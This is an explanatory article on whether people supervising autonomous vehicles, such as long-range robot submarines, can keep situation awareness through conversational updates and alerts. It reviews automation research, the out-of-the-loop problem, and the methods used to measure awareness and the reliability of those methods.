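# Situation awareness of people supervising autonomous systems, and whether conversational updates and alerts can maintain it

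## What does an operator need to know about a machine that works on its own?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military aviation, where fighter crews credited awareness with winning dogfights, and researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, anaesthesia and power stations. People who supervise robots, drones, underwater vehicles or driverless cars need it because, although the machine does nearly all the work, they must still know enough to notice trouble and step in.

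An operator, the person responsible for supervising the machine, may have little information about what it is doing. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 survey off south-west England by a 3.6-metre robot submarine. The submarine left Plymouth on 10 May and travelled about 2,000 km to the edge of the continental shelf and back over five weeks. No ship went with it, and its operators in Southampton had no link to it while it was under water. About every 12 to 24 hours, it surfaced, sent a subset of its readings by satellite and received its next instructions.

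On the fifth day the operators ordered a fresh calibration of the compass. The vehicle surfaced earlier than they expected. They sent it on to the next waypoint while they looked for the reason, and worked out that they had not allowed enough time for the calibration to finish. A second attempt appeared to succeed, so they ordered a run of about 90 km to the south. When the vehicle next surfaced, it was close to where it had started. According to the mission log, they sent their next instruction 55 hours after the start of that run. They immediately suspected the compass, confirmed the fault with a short test dive, and rebooted the vehicle from shore to restore the old settings. Then they split the long run into shorter ones to check the position more often. The engineers found the software bug only after the vehicle was recovered. It loaded bad compass values whenever a calibration failed.

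### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The usual definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, each of which depends on the one below it. At the lowest level, perception, a person notices the relevant things around them. At the second, comprehension, they understand what those things mean, and at the highest, projection, they anticipate what will happen to them soon.

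The operators in Southampton needed to know where the vehicle was, which is a question of perception. They got a satellite fix when it surfaced, and for the hours between fixes they had only the planned track.

Judging whether the submarine was behind schedule requires comprehension, and the tide made this difficult. Near the coast the submarine held a steady 0.7 metres per second through the water, but the tide caused its speed over the ground to vary from 0.35 to 1.05. An operator who saw the lowest figure and concluded that the propeller was failing would have perceived the speed correctly but misunderstood its cause.

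At the level of projection the operators had to ask whether the battery would last to the recovery point. Here there is some arithmetic to do:

time left = energy left ÷ (hotel load + propulsion power + power spent on holding depth)

The hotel load, which is the power drawn by the sensors, computers and radios, does not change with speed. Propulsion power grows with the cube of speed, so going a quarter faster nearly doubles it. An operator who tells a late vehicle to speed up is therefore using energy reserved for its return. Designers of newer interfaces take this into account. *LOTUSim-Energy* (2026) presents a simulator for offshore maintenance with drones. The simulator displays battery capacity and discharge so that operators can ease off an inspection and keep enough charge for a safe recovery.

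The compass trouble was a failure at the middle level that caused another at the level above. The operators had seen the early surfacing, but they did not yet understand that the vehicle was steering by bad values, so they projected a position 90 km from the true one.

### What there is to track

An operator has to follow roughly four things: the vehicle's health, its surroundings, the mission's progress, and what the machine is trying to do now and will do next.

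From a distance, operators have difficulty telling a fault in a vehicle from an effect of its surroundings. At the edge of the shelf, the submarine began to register the seabed as much closer than it was, and a safety rule repeatedly forced it to the surface. The operators could not work out why from their data. Later analysis attributed the false readings to the way the sensor, which was not broken, handled echoes in deep water, particularly water rich in plankton or sediment. The vehicle had arrived during the spring plankton bloom.

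An operator following a machine's progress also needs to know whether its work is any good. *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore-Launched AUV Surveys* (Bodenmann, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sister vehicle photographed the seabed around two disused oil sites in the North Sea and in a marine protected area in the autumn of 2022. The vehicle sent status messages giving its position and state at that moment. After each mission it also sent a summary that divided the whole dive into 54 equal slices and gave the average and lowest height above the seabed for each, along with a score for picture quality. At one oil site the scores were poor although the vehicle had kept its height well, so the operators lowered it from 5 metres to 4.6 and then to 4. The second step clearly improved the pictures.

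Operators used to know a vehicle's current goal and next action easily, because they had written them. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Ocean Co-Exploration Through Advanced Human-Robot Interaction* explains that underwater surveys typically follow a plan that the team fixes before the dive. The project it describes, completed in 2022, built tools for changing the plan during the dive through acoustic messages. Some control software lets the vehicle depart from the plan without the operator's approval. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, worked with one such system, in which a vehicle may switch objectives when the currents shift or its sensors detect something new, so its operator cannot tell the next action from the plan. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) argue that people supervising such machines have to understand what the system is doing and why.

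### Supervisory control and the people who do it

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. Its ten-step scale of levels of automation became the standard one. Each level describes how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does and how much the person does. At the bottom of the scale the person does everything, and around the middle the computer proposes an action and carries it out once the person approves. Even in this early scale, the steps near the top differ mainly in what the computer tells the person. It acts and then always informs them, informs them only if they ask, or informs them only when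 its program calls for it. On the tenth step it acts and ignores the person.

A single scale is too coarse for most real machines. The Autosub submarine steers, holds its depth and surfaces when it trips a safety limit, all without help, but people choose its route. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also pointed out that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A person who used to steer, for example, now has to watch a machine steer, which is a different job and, as later evidence will show, one that people do badly. This change is easy to miss in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, which defines automation as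 a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out.

Supervising an autonomous system can also mean several different jobs. The US Ocean Exploration Cooperative Institute (OECI) describes a shore-side operator who watches an uncrewed boat follow a planned mission and looks out for breakdowns and obstacles. It contrasts this with operating a tethered underwater robot, where someone may have to control the thrust and the arms in real time. The boat's operator has one vehicle to watch and, in principle, an unbroken view of it.

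Other operators divide their attention among many machines. Beckman reported in *Shore-based control gaining traction for inspection AUVs, survey USVs* that the contractor Oceaneering had set up four centres, in the US, Britain, Brazil and Norway, to supervise its underwater vehicles wherever they worked. An operator who switches between vehicles has to work out the current situation again each time, and Hastie and colleagues warn of overload.

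Some operators are on call and do something else until a warning comes. Pilots of underwater gliders, slow survey vehicles that can stay out for months, have traditionally spotted faults by going through the data themselves. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) shows how their job can move toward on-call work. It describes software that checks speed, heading and track in real time and warns the pilot of anything abnormal. Pilots then spend much less time watching screens, but may respond to a warning knowing almost nothing about the last few hours.

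On long missions, the boundaries between supervisory roles are less clear. The Southampton team could have the system notify them when the submarine surfaced, so they were partly on call. Phillips and his colleagues thought it unlikely that one person would monitor a whole deployment, so the software also had to let one operator hand over to another. The new operator gets the screen and the log, but not the previous operator's memory of what seemed odd, such as an early surfacing on the fifth day.

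### Awareness is not workload, trust or good judgement

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task demands. It matters for awareness because both use that capacity. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in. Operators may lose track of the situation when they are overloaded or when they are bored, so awareness does not simply rise or fall with workload. The central thesis of *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* is that staying aware takes active attention and inference, and so belongs in any account of a crew's workload. Claims that a display can increase awareness without any effort from the operator therefore deserve some suspicion.

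A US Army experiment suggests that workload, awareness and trust are distinct. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 army aviators juggle four tasks on a computer while an automatic helper could take over some of the load. The display either showed the helper's state and reasons or hid them, and the aviators either chose when to hand over a task or had the handover forced on them. Showing this information raised workload and went with poorer comprehension and projection. Trust depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary, and showing the information had no reliable effect on it. The aviators were busy with a multitasking test, so these results may not carry over to someone with twelve quiet hours between satellite messages.

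People's trust in a machine can also change without their learning anything about its condition. Hastie and colleagues asked 25 people on a university campus to deal with a simulated oil-rig emergency through a robot assistant, once with a lot of control and once with little. The amount of control made no significant difference to trust overall, but the order did affect how reliable people expected the robot to be. Those who began with little control expected it to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began with a lot. This was one significant item from a 14-item questionnaire, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the common observation that people can be confident in a machine they know little about.

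Making good decisions is also separate from being aware of the situation. At the other North Sea oil site, the operators knew that the pictures were below standard and that flying lower would help. They sensibly stayed at 5 metres because old structures stuck up from the seabed and no ship was near enough to rescue a trapped vehicle, so the pictures stayed mediocre despite the operators' good awareness. In the protected area, the vehicle broke off a dive after passing too close to the bottom. The cause was a deep pit in the seabed, but the satellite data were too coarse to show this. The operators followed their protocol, cancelled further dives and brought the vehicle home, a safe choice even though they didn't understand what had happened. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that an operator was aware, so researchers try to test operators' knowledge directly.

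### Four kinds of message

If the operator cannot watch the work, the system can send updates. A conversational interface sends them in ordinary language, by text or speech, and also lets the operator ask questions. *Keep Me in the Loop* describes one such interface, a chat assistant called MIRIAM, whose messages include examples of most of the kinds of information such a system can send.

An update is a routine message about progress or status that calls for no action, such as MIRIAM's notice that a vehicle "has reached Survey0", the first survey area. An alert is a message the system sends without being asked because something may need the operator's attention or action. An answer comes only when the operator asks a question. For example, one user asked for the estimated time of retrieval and learned that it was 58 minutes away. An explanation gives the reason for something the machine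 has done or is about to do. In an example from Hastie and colleagues, an operator sees a vehicle spiralling upward, asks why, and learns that it needs a satellite fix.

Whether a message should be an alert or an update depends as much on the mission as on the wording. MIRIAM issued an alert when a battery fell below 50%. The Autosub submarine had used about half its energy by the time it returned from its voyage, so the same message would have been an update at most. Software that cannot distinguish these cases will either send unnecessary alerts or fail to send necessary ones.

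Robb and colleagues hold that an interface of this kind can help operators maintain their awareness. The stronger claim at issue here is that alerts, updates, answers and explanations can replace the awareness operators used to get from doing the work. On a survey run from a ship, the operators often look through the photographs between dives, adjust the camera and notice things nobody told them to look for. The North Sea vehicle collected data at 8.3 megabytes per second, but its satellite link carried only 1.1 kilobytes per second, so somebody had to decide in advance what it would send. The selection covered picture quality well but included nothing that would report a pit in the seabed. An experiment showing that people with a chat window know more than people with only a map would support the weaker claim. The stronger one needs evidence that operators who rely on messages can also handle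 situations the message designers did not foresee.

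## Why do people lose track when the machine does the work?

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process well enough to notice a problem or take over. The submarine's operators in Southampton were in this state during its failed run south because they had no link to it. But people also lose track of machines right in front of them, even when every reading is on display.

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the control of industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that only someone who has been controlling the process all along can do this properly. Several things go wrong when a person stops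 controlling the process, and they should be considered separately because a message may fix one but not another.

### Attention goes to other work

People who watch an automatic system while doing another task tend to concentrate on the other task. Researchers call the result complacency, meaning that people fail to check the system because they assume it is working.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early experiment on this with 24 adults. Each person had three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and watching four gauges. Software took over the gauge task. Gauges drifted out of place sixteen times every ten minutes, and the software usually lit a red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green light marked "OK" stayed on, and the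 person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

For half the people, the software caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block until the last 20 minutes of the two hours. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, the people with the changeable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. They were soon catching over 80% of them, while the group with constant software stayed low. Whether the constant software was good or poor made no significant difference. People in that group seem to have settled on a view of the software early and stopped revising it, even when it missed seven faults in ten minutes. When the experimenters turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

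Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern with 40 people, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, people caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with the joystick and the fuel. In the 1992 version, the experimenters had told people to focus on those two tasks while still supervising the software. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this. An operator who is responsible for several vehicles or on call has to divide their attention in much the same way.

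It is less clear whether drivers do the same in partly automated cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report mixed findings in their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Some found that workload moved away from a suitable level, while others found that it stayed close to that of ordinary driving.

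Giving operators nothing else to do is not a lasting solution, because attention to a display on which little happens declines within about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. The green light in the gauge experiment is a small example of this problem, since it stayed on through every fault that the software missed. Bainbridge also doubted the old remedy of making operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators could easily press a button to acknowledge each update without taking it in, too.

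### Watching instead of doing

Even someone who keeps watching may learn less than someone who is in control. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings, in a form they can use for later decisions. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has not had that time and must act on very little information.

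Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this idea in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, did some of the work. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept, and it was smaller with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had changed from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

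In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people do a fast-changing control task on a simulator. They varied how person and computer divided four functions: monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. They also made the automation fail several times. People benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions while the automation worked, but those who had this help recovered worse when it failed.

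The awareness results fit less well with the theory that making decisions yourself is what keeps you aware. People had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer did the choosing, although performance improved only slightly. Perhaps the people who no longer had to choose used the spare capacity to look around. If so, passive watching may be harmful only when people spend the time they save on something else or on nothing.

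### Missing feedback and hidden reasoning

Automation can also hide problems from the operator because, as Bainbridge warned, a controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. If an uncrewed boat's rudder is damaged, the autopilot may steer harder and harder to one side to stay on course, and the operator's map looks normal until the rudder reaches its limit. A person at the wheel would have felt the pull long before. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements in what they control, and that they fail obviously rather than gradually. An alert about the rudder would follow this advice.

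van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, recount an older argument that automation as such does not put people out of the loop, and that the trouble comes from the poor information it gives them. If that were the whole story, good messages would be the whole answer.

Operators can have plenty of information and still be unable to judge whether the machine is right. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the person cannot check its decisions step by step as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so it is unclear what the operator should compare the result with. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought that if people must monitor a computer's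 decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This would be hard to achieve with the newest systems, whose reasoning, as van de Merwe and colleagues note, can be difficult or even impossible for people to understand.

### Skills fade

Taking over also requires skill at the job. Bainbridge described how a practised plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time monitoring, a practised operator may be a beginner again. When the readings start to swing, they cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a correction.

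Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge was especially worried about the next generation of operators. The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would not have it. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

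These losses happen slowly. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back with no significant loss of performance. But while the computer was in control, they noticed only a quarter to a half of its small errors, depending on the task. Attention can therefore lapse within ten minutes, well before skill fades. If an operator handles a simulated failure well after an hour of automation, that is little evidence of how well they could handle one after a year.

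### Does more automation always cost awareness?

Together, these causes suggest a trade-off in which more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. "More" automation could mean that the machine did more of one function, or that it took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

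| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It would be +1 if every increase in automation went with an increase in the other measure, and −1 if every increase went with a decrease. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly. The figures therefore describe how consistently performance after a failure got worse as automation increased. They don't measure how many seconds people lost or how many faults they missed.

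The result for awareness is the weakest finding. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including the 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber. The measure also combined direct tests of people's knowledge with errors that might indicate a lack of it, such as following wrong advice, so some of the apparent loss of awareness may be poor performance instead.

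The loss was greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this change, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68, and with performance after a failure it was −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. A plausible explanation proposed for the loss is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they receive, so someone who chooses the actions learns the situation by doing so. The paper also rejects the popular advice to aim for a medium level of automation, because it found no level below which the benefits came without any loss.

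Better displays might reduce the trade-off. NASA slides state that transparency (showing what the system is doing and why) can reduce the problems after a failure. The meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to real work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Three of those four measured awareness and found that automation had no effect on it. Only one measured performance after a failure, and it also found no effect. This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but four studies are weak evidence for the opposite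 conclusion.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also presented their own evidence, re-examining four simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with failures. The researchers found 17 moments in the records when the crew had probably lost track, which experts then examined. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurably worsening performance when something failed, but most of the participants were engineers working alone, not licensed operators in crews.

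*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the fullest test. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, with four degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation. The researchers saw neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected harm when something failed.

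Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections, two of which seem serious to me. First, a valve in the plant failed in the experiment, but the procedure system kept working. A crew with more help in handling a fault might well handle it better, but this is little evidence of what happens when the help itself fails. Second, the awareness test asked operators which readings were important but not what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The other objections were that the study had few crews, did not measure routine performance, and gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. The crews had reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, even though their measured performance did not suffer.

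The nuclear researchers answered that a null result is still informative, and that any effect outside the laboratory is probably very small. They later argued for a broader definition of automation failure. A sensor can feed bad data to automation that then works as designed, as happened in several aircraft accidents and when false seabed readings kept forcing the submarine to the surface. The laboratory experiments hardly cover such failures, in which neither a valve nor a computer is broken.

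The trade-off is well supported for newly trained people doing simple tasks, but its size for experts is unknown. I don't find the nuclear results very reassuring about remote vehicles, because a crew busy with a procedure is in a very different situation from one person waiting for a satellite message. The laboratory results may also understate how badly operators handle failures, because most experiments present several failures in one session and people usually handle the first one worst, while an operator of a reliable vehicle may see only one.

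### What a message could restore

In 2017 Endsley named this problem the automation conundrum. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, the more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Better automation can still reduce the total damage. If failures become ten times rarer and each does twice the damage, the total falls by four-fifths. But the person becomes a poorer safeguard as the machine improves, so a designer who relies on both the machine and the person will overestimate how safe the system is.

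Messages can supply some of the missing feedback. A report of the failed compass calibration, for example, would have kept the submarine's operators from ordering the long run south. An alert can also bring back an operator's attention when it has wandered, provided that the system recognises the fault. Messages do not keep skills from fading, because they give no practice in taking control.

Active involvement is hard to maintain through updates, because reading one is still receiving information, much like copying numbers into a log. Asking a question may be better, because the operator has to think about what they expect and what they do not know, but none of these experiments tested whether asking questions can substitute for making decisions. A more helpful interface also carries a risk if it recommends actions, because the meta-analysis found the greatest harm at the point where automation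 goes from describing the situation to recommending an action. Bainbridge expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking for themselves.

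## How is situation awareness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Showing that a chat window keeps operators aware requires a way to measure awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools for measuring it. Experimenters mostly pause the task to question people, question them while it runs, ask them to rate their own awareness, or infer awareness from how well they perform. These methods often disagree, so the choice of method can determine which interface looks better.

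### Four ways to score an operator

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers list the goals of a job and what an operator must know to meet each one, then turn that knowledge into questions about perception, comprehension and projection. They stop a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, hide the displays and ask a random selection of the questions. Then they check the answers against what was true when the simulation stopped.

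Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used a test of this kind in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (this is Tristan Endsley, not Mica). Thirty-one people spent 24 minutes on a simulated flying task, watching dials, taking over from a failing autopilot, changing radio frequencies and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. The experimenters stopped the task twelve times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six each on perception, comprehension and projection. A perception question might be whether a pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising, which depends on several pumps at once, and a projection question might be whether the tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds.

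People averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six at each level. Someone who guessed every answer would get about three right, so 4.87 is roughly what people would score if they knew 62% of the answers and guessed the rest.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Frank Durso and colleagues tried with air traffic controllers in the 1990s, operators answer questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. The experimenter then times the answer. Operators who have the fact in mind, or know exactly where to find it, answer faster than those who have lost track and must search. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates workload.

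The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on the operator's own opinion. After the task, the operator gives ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three are about the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four are about the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity, and three are about understanding: how much information there was, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is:

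awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

It can run from −14 to 46.

Researchers can also infer awareness from performance. They introduce a fault and see whether the operator reacts, as in the experiment with the four gauges. This doesn't interrupt the operator, but the reaction also depends on skill, procedures and luck. An operator can therefore pass without being aware, as the North Sea operators would have when their vehicle encountered the pit.

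### One operator, two scores

Suppose an operator is watching a robot submarine on a quiet shift. A current has begun to slow the submarine, so it is falling behind schedule and using more charge than planned, but the operator has not noticed. An experimenter freezes the task and asks the operator eight questions.

| Question | Level | Operator's answer | Truth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which leg of the survey is it on? | Perception | Fourth | Fourth | 1 |
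| How deep is it, to within 5 m? | Perception | 80 m | 82 m | 1 |
| How much charge is left, to within 5 points? | Perception | 70% | 55% | 0 |
| How fast is it moving over the ground, to within 0.1 m/s? | Perception | 0.7 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 |
| Is the propeller working normally? | Comprehension | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Is it on schedule? | Comprehension | Yes | No | 0 |
| Will it finish this leg within the hour? | Projection | Yes | No | 0 |
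| Will it reach the recovery point with charge to spare? | Projection | Yes | No | 0 |

The operator scores three out of eight and gets both projection questions wrong. But on SART, the same operator reports a calm shift. The ratings total 5 for demand, 19 for supply and 18 for understanding, so the score is 18 − (5 − 19) = 32, more than three-quarters of the way up the scale.

A second operator has noticed the current and answers seven of the eight questions correctly. This operator finds the situation complicated and wants better information about the current, so the ratings add up to 15 for demand, 19 for supply and 14 for understanding. The SART score is 14 − (15 − 19) = 18. The second operator knows more than the first but scores 14 points lower, and 10 of those points come from the higher demand rating.

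The numbers are invented, but real scores often disagree too. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. People's self-ratings tend to reflect their confidence, their workload and how well the task went. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used SART but analysed its three parts separately as well as the total. It cites a study in which control-room operators' ratings of demand and supply were associated with workload, but their ratings of understanding were not. An interface that raises SART scores may therefore only have made people feel less busy.

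Self-ratings are still useful alongside an objective test. They can show that an operator feels well informed and so has no reason to look for problems, which the freeze score alone would not reveal.

### Knowing a fact and knowing where to find it

A freeze probe hides the displays and tests what operators hold in mind. If the displays stay visible, operators can also look up the answer, and a quick answer may come from memory or from the screen. People at work use their displays as a kind of memory, and they have little reason to memorise a depth reading that is always on the screen. By this argument, hiding the screen makes competent operators look worse than they are.

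The difference is especially important for a conversational interface, which is built for lookup. An operator who can ask for the battery level at any time has little reason to remember it. If a freeze probe hides the chat window, this operator might score no better than someone who never had a chat window. With the window left open, the operator could type the experimenter's question into the chat and copy out the reply, so a high score would mainly show that the chat system was accurate and quick. A fair trial should test people both ways and report the results separately.

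The kind of knowledge an operator needs depends on how much time they have and how recent the available information is. A driver who must take the wheel within seconds must already be aware of the traffic, whereas someone planning tomorrow's dive can look things up. The operators in Southampton could look up only the submarine's last message and had to project the rest.

Both question methods also relieve operators of part of their job, which is to work out what to ask. The Southampton operators might have answered correctly if someone had asked whether the compass calibration had enough time to finish, but they needed to think of that question themselves before sending the vehicle on. Of the four methods, only an unannounced fault tests whether operators do this, so performance measures are worth keeping despite their flaws.

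### Comparing SAGAT with SPAM

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM across 243 studies. One of her main criteria was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices. SAGAT detected such a difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64% of the studies that used it. When Endsley kept only the 64 studies that had used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the task and enough participants, SAGAT's sensitivity rose to 94%.

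None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or raised workload, though a common objection is that stopping the task disrupts it. Six of 15 studies did find such harm from SPAM, which asks questions while the task continues. This makes sense, since answering a question while flying an aircraft is an extra task. SPAM scores also correlated with workload, and people who can postpone a question until things calm down may appear more aware than they were at the busy moment. Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the objection that SAGAT only tests memory.

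These results favour SAGAT, although Endsley was reviewing a method she invented. Judging a test by its sensitivity is also awkward because it means assuming that the researchers' expectations are correct. If they expect two displays to differ in the awareness they produce, but the displays don't, a test that correctly shows no difference counts as insensitive. Expectations about automation have often been wrong, as in the experiments where awareness rose with more automation.

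There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that every question ranked people the same way. Some inconsistency is natural, because a person can know the depth but not the battery level, but it makes a score from a few questions hard to interpret. Bogg (2022), in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, came to doubt SAGAT after people who performed well with a voice agent scored very low on it.

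*Measuring Situation Awareness* nevertheless recommends SAGAT as the current best practice, relying heavily on Endsley's reviews. Salmon, Stanton and Walker, in *Situation awareness measurement*, found none of 17 measures adequate by itself for military command and control, and advised using several together. There is even less agreement outside the laboratory. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that systems under test must often maintain or improve awareness, but testers have no standard way to measure it.

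### Do people with better scores perform better?

Endsley's review also reported that awareness predicts performance well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that her method had inflated these figures. She gave a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and she averaged only the correlations that were significant or close to it. She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is true, but she used the results themselves to decide what was relevant.

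The effect of this choice is easy to calculate. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding it significant in a single test. The chance that at least one of three independent tests succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

So about four in five such papers would get full marks, and the share would be higher for papers with more correlations. The averages were too high for a related reason. With 24 people, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds, so no study of that size could add a lower value to the averages.

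Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations they reported. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the individual correlations were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers gave no figures for a total of 139 further results or said only that they were not significant.

A fuller meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness may go with slightly worse performance. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reports a moderate positive association.

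Noisy tests probably explain part of why the measured correlation between awareness and performance is weak. If an awareness test had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.26. But some of the weakness must be real, because performance does not depend on awareness alone. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that interventions that improve awareness may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. So a trial showing that people with a chat window answer more questions correctly is not enough to show that they would handle a failure better.

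### Predicting awareness from the body

Researchers can't keep freezing a real mission to question the operator, so they have tried to estimate awareness from physiological signals. Smith and colleagues used six kinds of sensor to record their 31 participants' electrical brain activity (EEG), blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They then trained statistical models to predict each person's freeze-probe scores from these signals.

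The figures below give the share of the variation in scores that each model predicted on trials not used to train it. Zero means the model did no better than guessing the average score every time.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
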